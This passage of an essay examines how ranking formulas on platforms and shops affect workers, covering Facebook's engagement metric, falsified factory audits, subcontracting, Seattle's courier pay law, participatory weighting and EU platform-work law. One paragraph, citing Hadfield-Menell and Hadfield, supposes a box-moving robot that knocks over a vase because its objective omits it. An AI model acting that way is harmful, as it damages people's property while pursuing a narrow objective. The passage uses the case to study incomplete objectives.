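These accounts come from people who had reasons to fault Facebook. BuzzFeed's traffic had fallen by 13% in the first half of 2018, and a political party may prefer to blame an algorithm for its own attacks. But Facebook's own data scientists concluded that the heavy weight on reshares amplified angry voices. *Ranking for engagement* (Germano, Gómez and Sobbrio, 2026), an outside study using surveys from Italy and the United States, also finds that the update contributed to more extreme views and more hostility between political camps.

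Some of the shift would have happened even if publishers had not changed what they posted. *Demographic Divides in Political Content Exposure on Facebook* (2026) finds that the update filtered out a lot of non-political material from Pages that drew little engagement, while political posts probably remained because they start arguments.

Facebook's spokesman Andy Stone replied that a ranking change was not the source of the world's divisions, some of which had been growing for decades. This is true, but staff had complained more narrowly in their memos that the formula rewarded anger. Lars Backstrom, a vice president of engineering, said people will find ways to exploit any optimisation, and that Facebook had a team to track them down. A spokeswoman told Metz that the company had tested versions of the metric before launch and kept refining it. Clegg (2021) answered the newspaper's series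 on the company's behalf in *What the Wall Street Journal got wrong*.

The change worked by the company's own metrics, slowing the fall in comments and mostly raising the number of daily users. In spring 2020, Facebook removed part of the boost for posts likely to spread through long chains of reshares, but only for civic and health topics and in a few countries. When staff proposed going further to protect well-being, Zuckerberg was willing to test the idea but not to launch it if there was "a material tradeoff with MSI", a metric Facebook had introduced for the sake of well-being.

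Facebook was also slow to make smaller repairs. Staff warned about the risk of promoting controversial posts when Facebook made emoji reactions worth five likes in 2017, according to The Week's *Facebook reportedly gave the angry emoji 5 times as much weight*. Facebook later cut the angry reaction to 1.5 points, and planned to cut it to zero only around October 2020.

### Factories that prepare for the audit

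Anyone could see how publishers changed what they published, but a factory can change what an auditor sees without changing its conditions. In 2006 an administrator at a Chinese pen factory told *BusinessWeek* how it had passed a labour audit for Walmart. Walmart had already caught the factory breaking its rules three times, and a fourth offence would have ended the relationship. A consultant offered to secure a pass for $5,000, advised on producing convincing false records, told managers what questions to expect and suggested sending workers with grievances away for the day. According to the administrator, the factory passed without changing its practices.

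Falsifying records can be cheaper for a factory than improving conditions. Suppose proper overtime pay would cost $100,000 a year, false records cost $5,000, and a factory caught cheating loses $300,000 in sales. Cheating is cheaper unless the chance of getting caught exceeds 95,000 / 300,000, or about 32%. A shop can lower that threshold by punishing fraud more heavily. But if it also demotes factories that honestly report bad conditions, it gives them a stronger reason to start lying.

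Whether a company is caught misreporting depends partly on who chooses and pays its auditor. In the Indian state of Gujarat, industrial plants used to hire their own pollution auditors, who systematically reported emissions just below the legal limit when the true figures were typically higher. In a two-year experiment, the economist Esther Duflo and colleagues assigned auditors to plants at random, paid them from a central fund and had some of their readings rechecked. The auditors falsely reported far fewer plants as compliant, and the plants cut their pollution.

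A shop could do the same with labour audits and add unannounced visits, which would reveal a locked exit or a child at a sewing machine, but not time cards that a manager falsifies every week. Pollution is also easier to recheck than a supervisor's threats. The shop could rotate the indicators that count, so that a factory can't prepare for only three of them. But then an honest factory that can afford only one improvement can't tell which would help its ranking, and scores from different years become hard to compare.

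### Moving workers out of the score

If a score covers only direct employees, a company can also raise it by outsourcing its worst jobs. Suppose a delivery company employs 600 couriers whose conditions score 0.8 and 400 whose conditions score 0.4, for an average of 0.64. If it hands the 400 jobs to a subcontractor where conditions score 0.3, its own score rises to 0.8, even though the average for all 1,000 couriers falls to 0.6.

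German food delivery shows how easily companies can shift work to subcontractors. The large platforms there have treated their own couriers as employees, entitled to the minimum wage, sick pay and paid holidays, which gives them a reason to outsource. Fairwork's first three German reports show subcontracting gradually becoming the dominant arrangement in delivery and ride-hailing, according to *The Regulatory Implications of Subcontracting Practices*. In its fourth report, Fairwork found that it was still spreading in food delivery. osna.fm's *Delivery Giant Faces Accusations of Exploiting Workers* reports that Lieferando planned to cut about 2,000 driver jobs and outsource more of its deliveries. heise online's *Criminal allegations* describes reports of exploitation and forced undeclared work in the supply chains of Uber Eats, Wolt and others, which led the labour minister, Bärbel Bas,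 to consider making platforms employ their couriers directly.

None of these companies was trying to improve its position in a ranking. They could save on wages and obligations whether or not anyone scored them, so the German case can't show how much more outsourcing a labour criterion would cause.

Counting subcontracted workers would stop a company from raising its score by outsourcing, but the platform would need pay records from the company's subcontractors, who can falsify them as easily as a factory can. If a marketplace gives new sellers an average score, a seller with a bad score can also escape it by closing the account and opening another.

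### When higher pay attracts more couriers

Pay rules can fail without any deception, because workers respond to them too. Suppose a courier earns $5 a delivery and makes four deliveries an hour, and the platform then doubles the rate. More people log in, customers order less because delivery costs more, and each courier gets half as many jobs, so couriers still earn $20 an hour.

| | Pay per delivery | Deliveries per hour | Hourly income |
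|---|---|---|---|
| Before | $5 | 4 | $20 |
| After | $10 | 2 | $20 |

Something similar happened in Seattle, where since January 13, 2024, delivery apps have had to pay at least $0.44 a minute plus $0.74 a mile, or $5 if that is more, not counting tips. So a delivery of 15 minutes and four miles must pay at least $9.56. *Delivering Higher Pay?* (An, Garin and Kovak, 2025) studies the effect with records from Gridwise, an app drivers use to track their work across platforms. It compares drivers who had mostly worked in Seattle before the law with drivers elsewhere in Washington State, from about five months before the change to six months after.

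Average base pay for deliveries in the city more than doubled. The table shows the effect on the more active half of drivers. Their base pay rose by less because many of their deliveries were outside the city, where the law did not apply.

| Per delivery | Before | Effect of the law |
|---|---|---|
| Base pay | $4.88 | +$4.09 |
| Tips | $5.13 | −$1.51 |
| Bonuses and adjustments | $0.33 | +$0.92 |
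| Total | $10.37 | +$3.56 |

Total pay per delivery rose by 34%, but drivers who kept working made 26% fewer deliveries a month. These changes nearly cancel out (1.34 × 0.74 ≈ 0.99), and An and colleagues found no effect on monthly earnings after the first month. Drivers don't seem to have gained free time either, since their hours didn't clearly fall, although that estimate is imprecise. On Uber Eats and Grubhub, where the data are more detailed, the unpaid wait between jobs grew by about five minutes, and drivers travelled further to reach the next one.

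An and colleagues think that new drivers explain much of this. Within three months, people who had started after the law took effect were making most of Seattle's deliveries, while in the rest of the state established drivers made twice as many as newcomers. But the evidence is indirect. Relative to the size of each market before the law, newcomers made about as many deliveries in Seattle as in the rest of the state. The two markets differed because established drivers in Seattle lost work as total orders fell.

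The platforms' response also helped keep drivers' monthly earnings from rising. Several added a fee of about $5 to Seattle orders, and Uber Eats and Instacart stopped customers from tipping at checkout. Monthly earnings would have risen if tips per delivery had held steady. An and colleagues can't tell whether the companies removed the tipping option to soften the price increase or to turn drivers against the law. If the aim was to turn drivers against it, the long-run effect of such a law could be better than the first six months suggest.

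Hall, Horton and Knoepfle (2023), in *Ride-Sharing Markets Re-Equilibrate*, followed Uber in 36 American cities for 138 weeks, during which the company changed its base fares at different times in different places. When a fare went up, drivers at first earned more per hour, but most of the gain had disappeared after about eight weeks. In the long run, a 10% higher fare reduced the share of working time that drivers spent with passengers by about 7% and the extra "surge" charge at busy times by about 2%. Hourly earnings rose by only 0.7%, which could be due to chance. Two of the three researchers worked for Uber and owned its shares, and the third was married to a former employee. Their finding suits a company that would rather not raise pay, but the Seattle study found a similar result using another company's data.

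Other evidence is more favourable to pay rules. Hall and colleagues also conclude that higher fares left drivers somewhat better off. In Seattle, the less active drivers made no fewer deliveries after the law. Their monthly earnings seem to have risen by about 30% from only $62, but the estimate is too uncertain to rule out chance. An and colleagues also cite research on New York's 2019 pay standard for ride-hailing. That research found that a 10% price increase cut trips by only 6.8%. If the number of drivers had stayed the same and their pay had risen in line with prices, their total income would have risen by about 2.5%.

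In the model An and colleagues use, a higher rate per task raises each driver's earnings only if something limits the entry of new drivers and demand falls by a smaller percentage than pay rises. Ordinary employment differs because an employer gives shifts to a fixed staff. When Seattle raised its general minimum wage, people who already had jobs lost some hours, but this offset only part of their raise, while newcomers found it harder to get hired.

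A restaurant list that favoured platforms or restaurants with high pay per delivery could meet its target without raising anyone's hourly income, because pay per delivery doesn't account for waiting time. An hourly guarantee that includes waiting time avoids this problem, but it costs the platform more as more couriers log in, so the platform may turn some away, as one version of Work4Food does.

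Couriers can adapt to an hourly guarantee as well. A courier could log in at home, refuse every job and wait for the top-up. To prevent this, the platform would have to require couriers to accept most offers, which takes away some of the flexibility that draws people to the work. About 15% of the drivers in the Gridwise data use more than one delivery app on a given day. If two platforms each guarantee an hourly wage, both might pay the same driver for the same half hour of waiting.

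### What happens to workers at a demoted supplier

Demoting a product puts pressure on its supplier, but it may also hurt the supplier's workers. Whether conditions improve depends on how much an improvement costs compared with the sales it would win back. In the jacket shop, with a weight of 0.2 on the labour score, jacket A has a total of 0.84 and loses first place to B, which has 0.90. Suppose A's factory can raise its labour score from 0.2 to 0.6 for 10 cents a jacket, which it passes on to the shop. A has a 10% chance of selling, so the shop's expected profit from it falls by one cent. A's total rises to 0.91 and it returns to first place. If the same improvement costs 50 cents a jacket, A's total reaches only 0.87. The ranking then gives the factory no reason to make the improvement, and the factory may lay people off or look for a shop that doesn't consider working conditions.

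A shop's average labour score can rise even if no factory improves its conditions. Suppose two factories each employ 100 people and have labour scores of 0.2 and 0.9. If orders shift until the first employs 50 people and the second 150, the average score per worker rises from 0.55 to 0.725. The 50 people who lost their jobs may be much better off if the second factory hired them. If that factory is in another country, they may have to take worse work or find none, and the average no longer includes them.

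Evidence from activist campaigns, a related kind of pressure, is mildly encouraging. In the 1990s, activists campaigned against brands that bought from Indonesian clothing and shoe factories. The economists Ann Harrison and Jason Scorse found large increases in real wages at the targeted factories and no significant loss of jobs, although profits and investment fell and smaller plants became more likely to close. But the activists wanted the brands to improve their factories, whereas a ranking formula only shifts sales to other sellers, and a seller who drops in the ranking may not know why.

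A shop could make improvement more likely by telling suppliers what to fix, giving them a year before it demotes them and promising orders to those that succeed. It could reward progress as well as the current score, so that a factory that moves from 0.2 to 0.4 would gain something even if it is still behind its rivals. But a reward for progress gives factories a reason to score badly at the first audit. A factory that alternates between 0.4 and 0.6 could collect the reward every second year, unless the shop deducts as much for a fall as it adds for a rise. The reward also does nothing for an employer that has always treated people well.

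### Asking the workers

One way to find out whether a criterion is helping is to ask workers directly about their hourly income after costs, their injuries and whether they can refuse overtime. In Seattle, the platforms' figures for base pay would have suggested success, while a question about monthly earnings would have revealed the problem. The survey needs to include subcontracted workers, people the platform turned away and people who have left, because a company's own figures are most likely to omit them. It also has to be fairly large. If couriers' hourly incomes typically vary by $8, two surveys of 400 people each can't distinguish a change of less than about $1.10 an hour from chance.

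Workers may say that everything is fine, with or without coaching from a manager, if they know that a bad score will mean fewer orders for their factory. The shop can reduce this pressure by keeping their answers anonymous and using them to judge the formula as a whole, not to rank individual factories.

Someone also has to act on the results. Facebook repeatedly surveyed its users in the summer of 2018, a few months after it introduced the new metric, and many said their feeds had got worse. Two years later, the company was still weighing each fix against its effect on the metric.

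## Who decides which social criteria count, and can law require them?

Facebook staff surveyed tens of thousands of users before the company chose the weights for its "meaningful social interactions" metric, but the decision was the company's. A shop or delivery company that added a labour term to its ranking formula would have similar power over people who never agreed to it. Some people think companies should not use their rankings this way, while others reply that every ranking already favours someone.

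### Whose money, and whose values?

The economist Milton Friedman made the classic case against such spending in a 1970 essay on the social responsibility of business. He argued that managers who spend company money on a social cause are in effect taxing owners, customers or staff and deciding where the tax goes, although nobody elected them to do either. In the jacket shop, showing jacket B instead of A costs 8 cents per display, or $4 million over 50 million displays. The owners could have kept that money or given it to a garment workers' charity. A shopper might also object because they believe a badly paid factory job is better than the alternatives in that town, and don't want the shop to overrule that view by changing what they see.

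The reply is that no ranking is neutral. When the shop ranks by profit, it puts A first even though shoppers are more likely to buy C, so it already favours its owners' interests over its customers' tastes. In *What are you optimizing for?*, Stray and colleagues add that platforms mostly fix the problems their designers notice, which gives the designers' own moral views an advantage. Even a perfect market would not count everyone equally. In *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment*, Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield (2018) explain that such a market maximises a sum of everyone's welfare, weighted by what each person owned at the start, so a machinist who owned almost nothing counts for very little.

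Friedman's supporters can accept all this and still object. If every ranking favours someone, somebody has to choose whom, but that doesn't entitle an engineer at the shop to do it. Owners have a recognised claim to a company's profits, and customers know that shops want to make money, but nobody has agreed to the engineer's idea of fair pay.

This is a good argument against secret or arbitrary criteria. It is much weaker if the owners approve the cost, the shop tells its customers, and the standard comes from outside the company, such as a legal minimum wage or a union agreement. It is also weaker for a delivery company, which sets its couriers' pay itself, than for a shop, which is judging somebody else's factory.

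Company law rarely forbids this kind of spending. In Delaware, where many large American companies are registered, directors owe duties to the company and its shareholders, but courts seldom second-guess informed decisions made in good faith. Directors who argue that better working conditions will protect the brand or keep suppliers reliable are usually safe. The limits became clearer in 2010, when a Delaware judge struck down a plan by the directors of Craigslist, a classified advertising site, to restrict what eBay, a minority shareholder, could do with its shares. The directors said they were protecting the site's public-service culture. The judge held that a for-profit company could not justify the plan by openly rejecting the aim of increasing its value to shareholders, but did not require Craigslist to charge for its free adverts.

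British law requires directors to promote the company's success for the benefit of its members, while having regard to employees, suppliers and the community. Many American states let a company register as a benefit corporation, with a social purpose in its charter. A labour criterion that costs a few cents per display would therefore normally be lawful. Directors would take a bigger risk if they told minority shareholders that they meant to give up profit indefinitely.

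### Cases the formula does not cover

Even if everyone agreed on a criterion, no formula could cover every situation. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield compare the objectives that engineers give to software with contracts between people. A seemingly complete contract to deliver 100 pounds of peas next Tuesday for $200 does not cover a hurricane that destroys the crop, or a delivery of rotten peas. A complete contract would set the reward for every action in every circumstance. Nobody can write one, because people cannot foresee everything, drafting takes time, and courts cannot verify some of the facts. Software objectives are incomplete for much the same reasons.

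Incomplete contracts still work because laws and customs fill the gaps. Suppose someone is paid for each box they carry across a room, and a vase later appears in the way. The contract does not mention vases, but the person walks around the vase because they expect that breaking it would mean paying for the damage, losing the job or feeling ashamed. A robot rewarded only for moving boxes knocks it over. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield conjecture that any robust solution will have to draw on norms from outside the objective. The right action depends on the setting, and breaking the vase may be fine if the boxes contain urgent medical equipment, so they do not mean that engineers should program in a fixed list of values.

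A delivery company could have the same problem. Suppose its engineers write a formula in spring that counts delivery time and couriers' hourly income, and the roads freeze in January. A human dispatcher would probably stop sending cyclists down the steepest street without needing a rule about ice, but the software will keep sending them unless someone can overrule it. Economists use the term "control right" for the authority to decide what happens in situations a contract doesn't cover. If only the company's managers hold that right, they decide every such case, including those where safety costs the company money.

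The comparison has limits. A dispatch program cannot be shamed or fired, so any penalty has to fall on the company. Outside institutions also protect only the workers they reach, so a machinist in a town that labour inspectors rarely visit gets little help from them.

Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield cite work by the economists Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom on jobs with several tasks, only some of which are easy to measure. If a school pays teachers by test scores, they may neglect creative problem-solving, so a fixed salary can work better. A labour score can have the same problem, because pay is usually easier to measure than safety. If the shop gives pay a large weight, a factory may raise wages and spend less on fire doors. The best weight on pay may therefore be lower than its importance alone would suggest, at least until the shop can measure safety too.

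### Voting on the weights

A company can ask the people affected by the weights how to set them, instead of leaving the choice to managers. Lee, Kusbit and colleagues made the best-known attempt in *WeBuildAI* (2019), working with 412 Food Rescue, a charity in Pittsburgh. Shops and canteens offer the charity surplus food, staff choose an organisation to receive each donation, and volunteers drive it there. On a busy day, one member of staff might place more than 100 donations. Staff often chose whichever organisation came to mind, and a fifth of the organisations received 70% of the donations.

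The charity wanted software to recommend recipients, but people disagreed about how to balance need against driving distance. Three staff members, eight people from recipient organisations, six volunteers (counting one couple as a single volunteer) and six donors each helped to build a model of their own preferences. They picked one possible recipient from each of 40 to 50 pairs. The recipients differed in travel time, local poverty, time since the last donation and other factors, and the software used the choices to estimate how much each factor mattered to each participant. Some participants also wrote their own scoring rules. Of the 15 who could choose between their own rules and the model learned from their choices, ten preferred the learned model.

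When a donation comes in, each person's model ranks the possible recipients and the software combines the rankings by Borda count. With three options, a first place earns 2 points, a second place 1 and a third place none. Lee and colleagues also asked the participants how much influence each group should have. On average, participants gave staff 46% of the votes, recipient organisations 24%, volunteers 19% and donors 11%.

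Here is an invented vote with those shares. For simplicity, everyone within a group agrees.

| Group | Votes | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Staff | 46 | Pantry | Shelter | After-school club |
| Recipient organisations | 24 | Shelter | After-school club | Pantry |
| Volunteers | 19 | Shelter | Pantry | After-school club |
| Donors | 11 | After-school club | Shelter | Pantry |

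The pantry gets 46 × 2 + 19 × 1 = 111 points. The shelter gets 46 × 1 + 24 × 2 + 19 × 2 + 11 × 1 = 143, and the after-school club gets 24 × 1 + 11 × 2 = 46. The shelter wins because nobody ranks it last, although the pantry has more first-choice votes (46 against 43).

Lee and colleagues replayed 1,760 past donations to compare the system's decisions with the staff's. Under the system, the Gini coefficient for donations across organisations fell from 0.68 to 0.42, and the less favoured half of the organisations received about 20% of donations instead of 5%. The food also went to poorer areas, with a median poverty rate of 21.6% compared with 18.3%, and the median distance fell from 6.15 miles to 5.5. The charity therefore faced less of a trade-off between equity and efficiency than it had feared. As in the courier replays, though, nobody could refuse a donation or a drive, and the software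 faced only some of the staff's practical constraints.

Participants generally thought the process was fair, and seeing one another's models corrected some false beliefs. Staff had assumed that volunteers cared most about short drives, but several volunteers gave need as much weight. One volunteer found that staff gave less weight than she did to poverty and access to food. She still considered the algorithm fair but trusted the charity less.

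### Majorities and fixed options

Voting leaves open how much influence each person should have. Three staff members shared 46 votes, about 15 each, while each of the eight people from recipient organisations had 3. The participants' reasoning was that staff know the whole operation. But couriers might object if a delivery company used the same reasoning to give its managers nearly half the votes.

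The method of combining people's weights also matters. Suppose an app ranks shifts only by length, and 60% of couriers want it to favour long shifts while 40% want it to favour short ones, equally strongly. Averaging gives long shifts a net weight of 0.6 − 0.4 = 0.2, so the app always ranks them first and the minority's votes don't change the ranking. Baharav, Boehmer and colleagues (2026), in *The End Justifies the Mean*, want each group to agree with the ranking on a share of pairs of items at least as large as its share of the population.

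They treat each set of weights as a direction and choose the direction with the smallest average squared angle to everyone's preferences. They call this the angular mean. In the shift example, the two groups' preferences point in opposite directions, so the angular mean is 72° from the majority's and 108° from the minority's. If the features of the shifts are spread evenly in every direction, the majority agrees with 60% of the resulting comparisons and the minority with 40%.

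Baharav and colleagues prove that, under that assumption of even spread, the angular mean meets their standard in general. In the shift example, oddly, the ranking has to rely heavily on a feature neither group cares about, such as the colour of the restaurant's sign, to get away from both groups' directions. Alternating between long and short shifts would be easier to defend. On the original data from three real studies, including the one of the food charity, people's preferences were similar enough for all the methods to work well. The methods differed greatly only when the researchers selected people who disagreed more.

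*WeBuildAI* let people vote only on factors that the researchers had selected from earlier interviews. *What If I Don't Like Any Of The Choices?* (2020), which examines an algorithm for assigning students to schools, argues that adding up individual preferences is not enough for democratic governance. Couriers who vote on how an app shares out deliveries may want a higher rate or an end to subcontracting, which no set of dispatch weights can give them. They would also need some say over what is put to a vote.

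*Scaling Participation in Modular AI Systems* (2026) suggests Borda voting as one way to govern AI systems that combine models from many contributors, though its researchers assembled and ran their test systems centrally. They also mention weighting decisions by contribution. For a labour criterion, that would give more say to people with the time and equipment to contribute, and the machinist is unlikely to have either.

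### Workers without a seat

The people who ate the food took no part in designing the charity's system. Lee and colleagues explain that these people usually did not know where the food came from, and that the charity did not have their contact details. Staff at the recipient organisations spoke for them instead.

Supply chains make it much harder to involve the workers a system affects. Jonathan Stray's *Aligning AI Optimization to Community Well-Being* (2020) proposes a process for companies that want to include a community's well-being in their systems. The company identifies the affected community, involves it, and chooses a useful metric with its help. It then uses the metric to judge managers, train the software, or both, and finally checks the results and adapts. A delivery company can manage the first step because it can contact its couriers through the app. A marketplace may not know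 which factory made a jacket, let alone who works there or who spun the yarn. If it consults only the people it can reach, it will probably hear from shoppers, sellers and perhaps its own warehouse staff. Each of these groups could sincerely vote for low prices that harm the factory's workers.

Representatives can give workers some say in which social criteria count. After the Rana Plaza factory building collapsed in Bangladesh in 2013, killing more than 1,100 people, over 200 clothing companies signed a binding agreement with trade unions on fire and building safety. Unions and companies had equal numbers of seats on its steering committee. A shop could use a similar body to give machinists a say in its labour score without having to find every worker. Workers in small workshops without a union would still have no representative.

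### What the Platform Work Directive covers

A company can cancel a voluntary arrangement when it becomes expensive, so workers may prefer rights they can enforce. The most relevant law for couriers is the European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2831* (2024), known as the Platform Work Directive. It applies to companies that organise paid work through an app or website and use automated systems to monitor people or make decisions about them. Its definition of automated decisions expressly includes access to assignments, earnings and the price of individual jobs, so it covers the ranking of couriers and their pay.

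| Article | What the platform must do |
|---|---|
| 9 | Tell workers the main parameters behind automated decisions and their relative importance, and tell them before making changes that affect working conditions |
| 10 | Evaluate the effects on workers at least every two years, with their representatives, and have a person decide whether to suspend or close an account |
| 11 | Explain automated decisions, answer a request for review within two weeks, and correct a decision that infringes a worker's rights or pay compensation |
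| 13 | Inform and consult workers' representatives before making substantial changes to these systems |
| 17 | Give authorities and representatives figures for average weekly hours and income on request |

Article 17 could also help with measurement, since outsiders often have to estimate couriers' earnings from a few interviews. Article 3 requires equal protection for people who work through an intermediary, which matters because subcontracting has spread. The directive also bars systems that put undue pressure on platform workers or endanger their health.

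The part with the most direct effect on pay covers employment status rather than algorithms. If a platform directs and controls someone's work, the law presumes that the person is an employee unless the platform proves otherwise. Employees are usually entitled to the minimum wage and sick pay. None of the articles requires a platform to give couriers' income any particular weight when it assigns orders. A company could keep a formula that ranks couriers by distance and customer ratings after explaining it, consulting the couriers' representatives and listening to their objections.

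The directive covers only some of these workers. A machinist who sews shirts sold on Taobao does not legally count as working through the platform. A nurse who finds a vacancy on a job board probably does not either, because a board that only lists vacancies does not organise the work.

Member states had until December 2, 2026 to write the directive into national law. All but four missed the deadline, Stawiska reports in *Only four EU countries met the deadline to implement law* (2026). Haász (2026) names the four as Estonia, Italy, Lithuania and Slovakia. About ten others had finished consultations or published plans, and a few already had laws covering parts of the directive. On the day of the deadline, the European Commission urged governments to act "swiftly, fully and effectively", according to The Brussels Times' *EU pushes nations to redefine gig workers’ status with sweeping new directive*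 (2026). In the other 23 countries, couriers generally cannot rely on the directive in a case against a private company until it is written into national law.

Older laws already give workers some protection. *EU Delays on Gig Worker Rights Leave Millions Without Protection* (Simet and Bacciarelli, 2026) describes a 2020 case in Bologna about Deliveroo, a meal delivery company whose system gave couriers less access to shifts if they had missed work, even if they had been ill or on strike. The case is especially relevant because it was about a ranking. The court ruled that penalising couriers in this way was unlawful, but it did not design a new formula. In August 2026, Dutch regulators fined Uber €825 million for dismissing drivers through automated systems.

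### When the invitations dry up

The Bologna couriers could point to a rule, but a gradual loss of work is much harder to challenge. In *Digital labour platforms decide who gets to work*, Wang (2026) shows this with freelancers whose invitations from clients slowly stop even though their accounts remain open. On Upwork, a marketplace for freelancers, a "Job Success Score" affects their place in search results, but they cannot see how often they appear. Fewer invitations could mean that demand has fallen, that clients prefer someone else or that the platform has changed the ranking.

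Suppose a translator received 12 invitations a month in spring and gets only four in autumn. These invented figures show three possible explanations.

| | Searches that match the translator's skills | Appearances on the first page | Invitations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spring | 1,200 | 300 | 12 |
| Autumn, if demand fell | 400 | 100 | 4 |
| Autumn, if the translator's rank fell | 1,200 | 100 | 4 |
| Autumn, if clients became less interested | 1,200 | 300 | 4 |

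The translator can see only the last column. Under Article 9, the platform would have to disclose that ratings count and roughly how much, but that would not show which of the three explanations is right. Article 11 gives the translator a right to an explanation of a decision, but each search may involve a separate small decision, so there could be hundreds of them and no obvious one to contest. The evaluation every two years might reveal that a whole group of freelancers had lost work, but it could easily miss one translator.

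Wang argues that useful records would link changes in a worker's ranking or eligibility to dates, types of job and the work available at the time. A reviewer could then compare similar periods, check that the platform had recorded ratings correctly and ask about any unexplained change. The table's first two columns would be enough to tell the three cases apart. Even then, a fall in rank would not prove unfair treatment, because better translators might have joined. Courts must be able to order a platform to disclose relevant evidence, including confidential information, but this helps only if someone has brought a case and the platform has kept the records.

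Legal status is another obstacle. Article 11 excludes "business users" as defined in the EU's Platform to Business Regulation, broadly people who sell to consumers through a platform in the course of their trade. That regulation requires platforms to disclose their main ranking parameters and, with some exemptions, to handle complaints, but it lets them withhold details that would help people manipulate the results. A self-employed plumber who finds household customers through an app may therefore have weaker rights to an explanation than a courier.

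Under the directive, the translator could find out what the platform takes into account, but probably not what they had lost because of the ranking. The directive's rights work better for sudden, identifiable decisions, such as a suspension or a refusal to pay. Outside Europe, most workers lack even these rights. The International Labour Organization adopted a convention on platform work in June 2026, but no country had ratified it by early November.

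### Disclosure to users and bans on goods

The EU's Digital Services Act requires online platforms such as marketplaces and social networks, except small ones, to set out the main parameters of their recommender systems in their terms and conditions. This includes which criteria matter most and why, and any options users have to change them. The largest platforms must also offer at least one version that does not rely on profiling the user, and must assess risks to society, including to fundamental rights. The act names several of these rights, such as privacy and non-discrimination, but not fair working conditions.

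A marketplace could comply with the act by explaining that it ranks products by relevance, price, past sales and seller performance. It would not have to publish the exact weights, and X withheld its own until August 2026. If the marketplace's formula had no labour term, a careful reader could notice that from the disclosure, but the act does not require the marketplace to add one.

The EU's Forced Labour Regulation goes further by banning products made with forced labour at any stage of production. From December 14, 2027, companies may not sell these products in the EU or export them from it. The ban covers online offers aimed at EU customers. Authorities can investigate and order a company to withdraw a product, but the regulation does not add a general duty for companies to check their supply chains.

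In the jacket shop, this is exclusion below a very low threshold. Forced labour means work that people do under threat of a penalty and have not freely agreed to do. That definition does not cover a factory that pays legal but miserable wages, so jacket A, with its labour score of 0.2, could well remain on sale and at the top of the ranking.

### Why a legal weight would be hard to enforce

A government could go further and require every shop to give working conditions a fixed weight, but companies could easily get around the rule. With a weight of 0.2 and profit in dollars, jacket B outranks A by 0.90 to 0.84. If the shop measures profit in cents instead, A scores 80.04 and B scores 72.18. The shop still uses the legal weight, but the labour score no longer makes any practical difference. To prevent this, inspectors would have to control the scale of every other term in the formula and recheck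 those scales whenever engineers changed the model.

A legal limit on outcomes is easier to check because inspectors can compare a courier's hourly income with the minimum wage without knowing how the company assigns orders. The limit also lets engineers find the cheapest way to comply, for example by adopting a method like Work4Food. However, it gives the company no legal reason to do better than the minimum.

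Collective bargaining could produce terms that are more ambitious and better suited to each company. The European Union's directive requires member states to promote it, including for workers' rights over automated management. A union and a delivery company could agree on a minimum hourly income that counts waiting time, a limit on how far the software sends cyclists, and a joint committee to approve changes to the dispatch formula. Such an agreement would give couriers a control right of their own. The union would need access to the company's records to check that the software followed the agreement, and enough members for the company to take its objections seriously.
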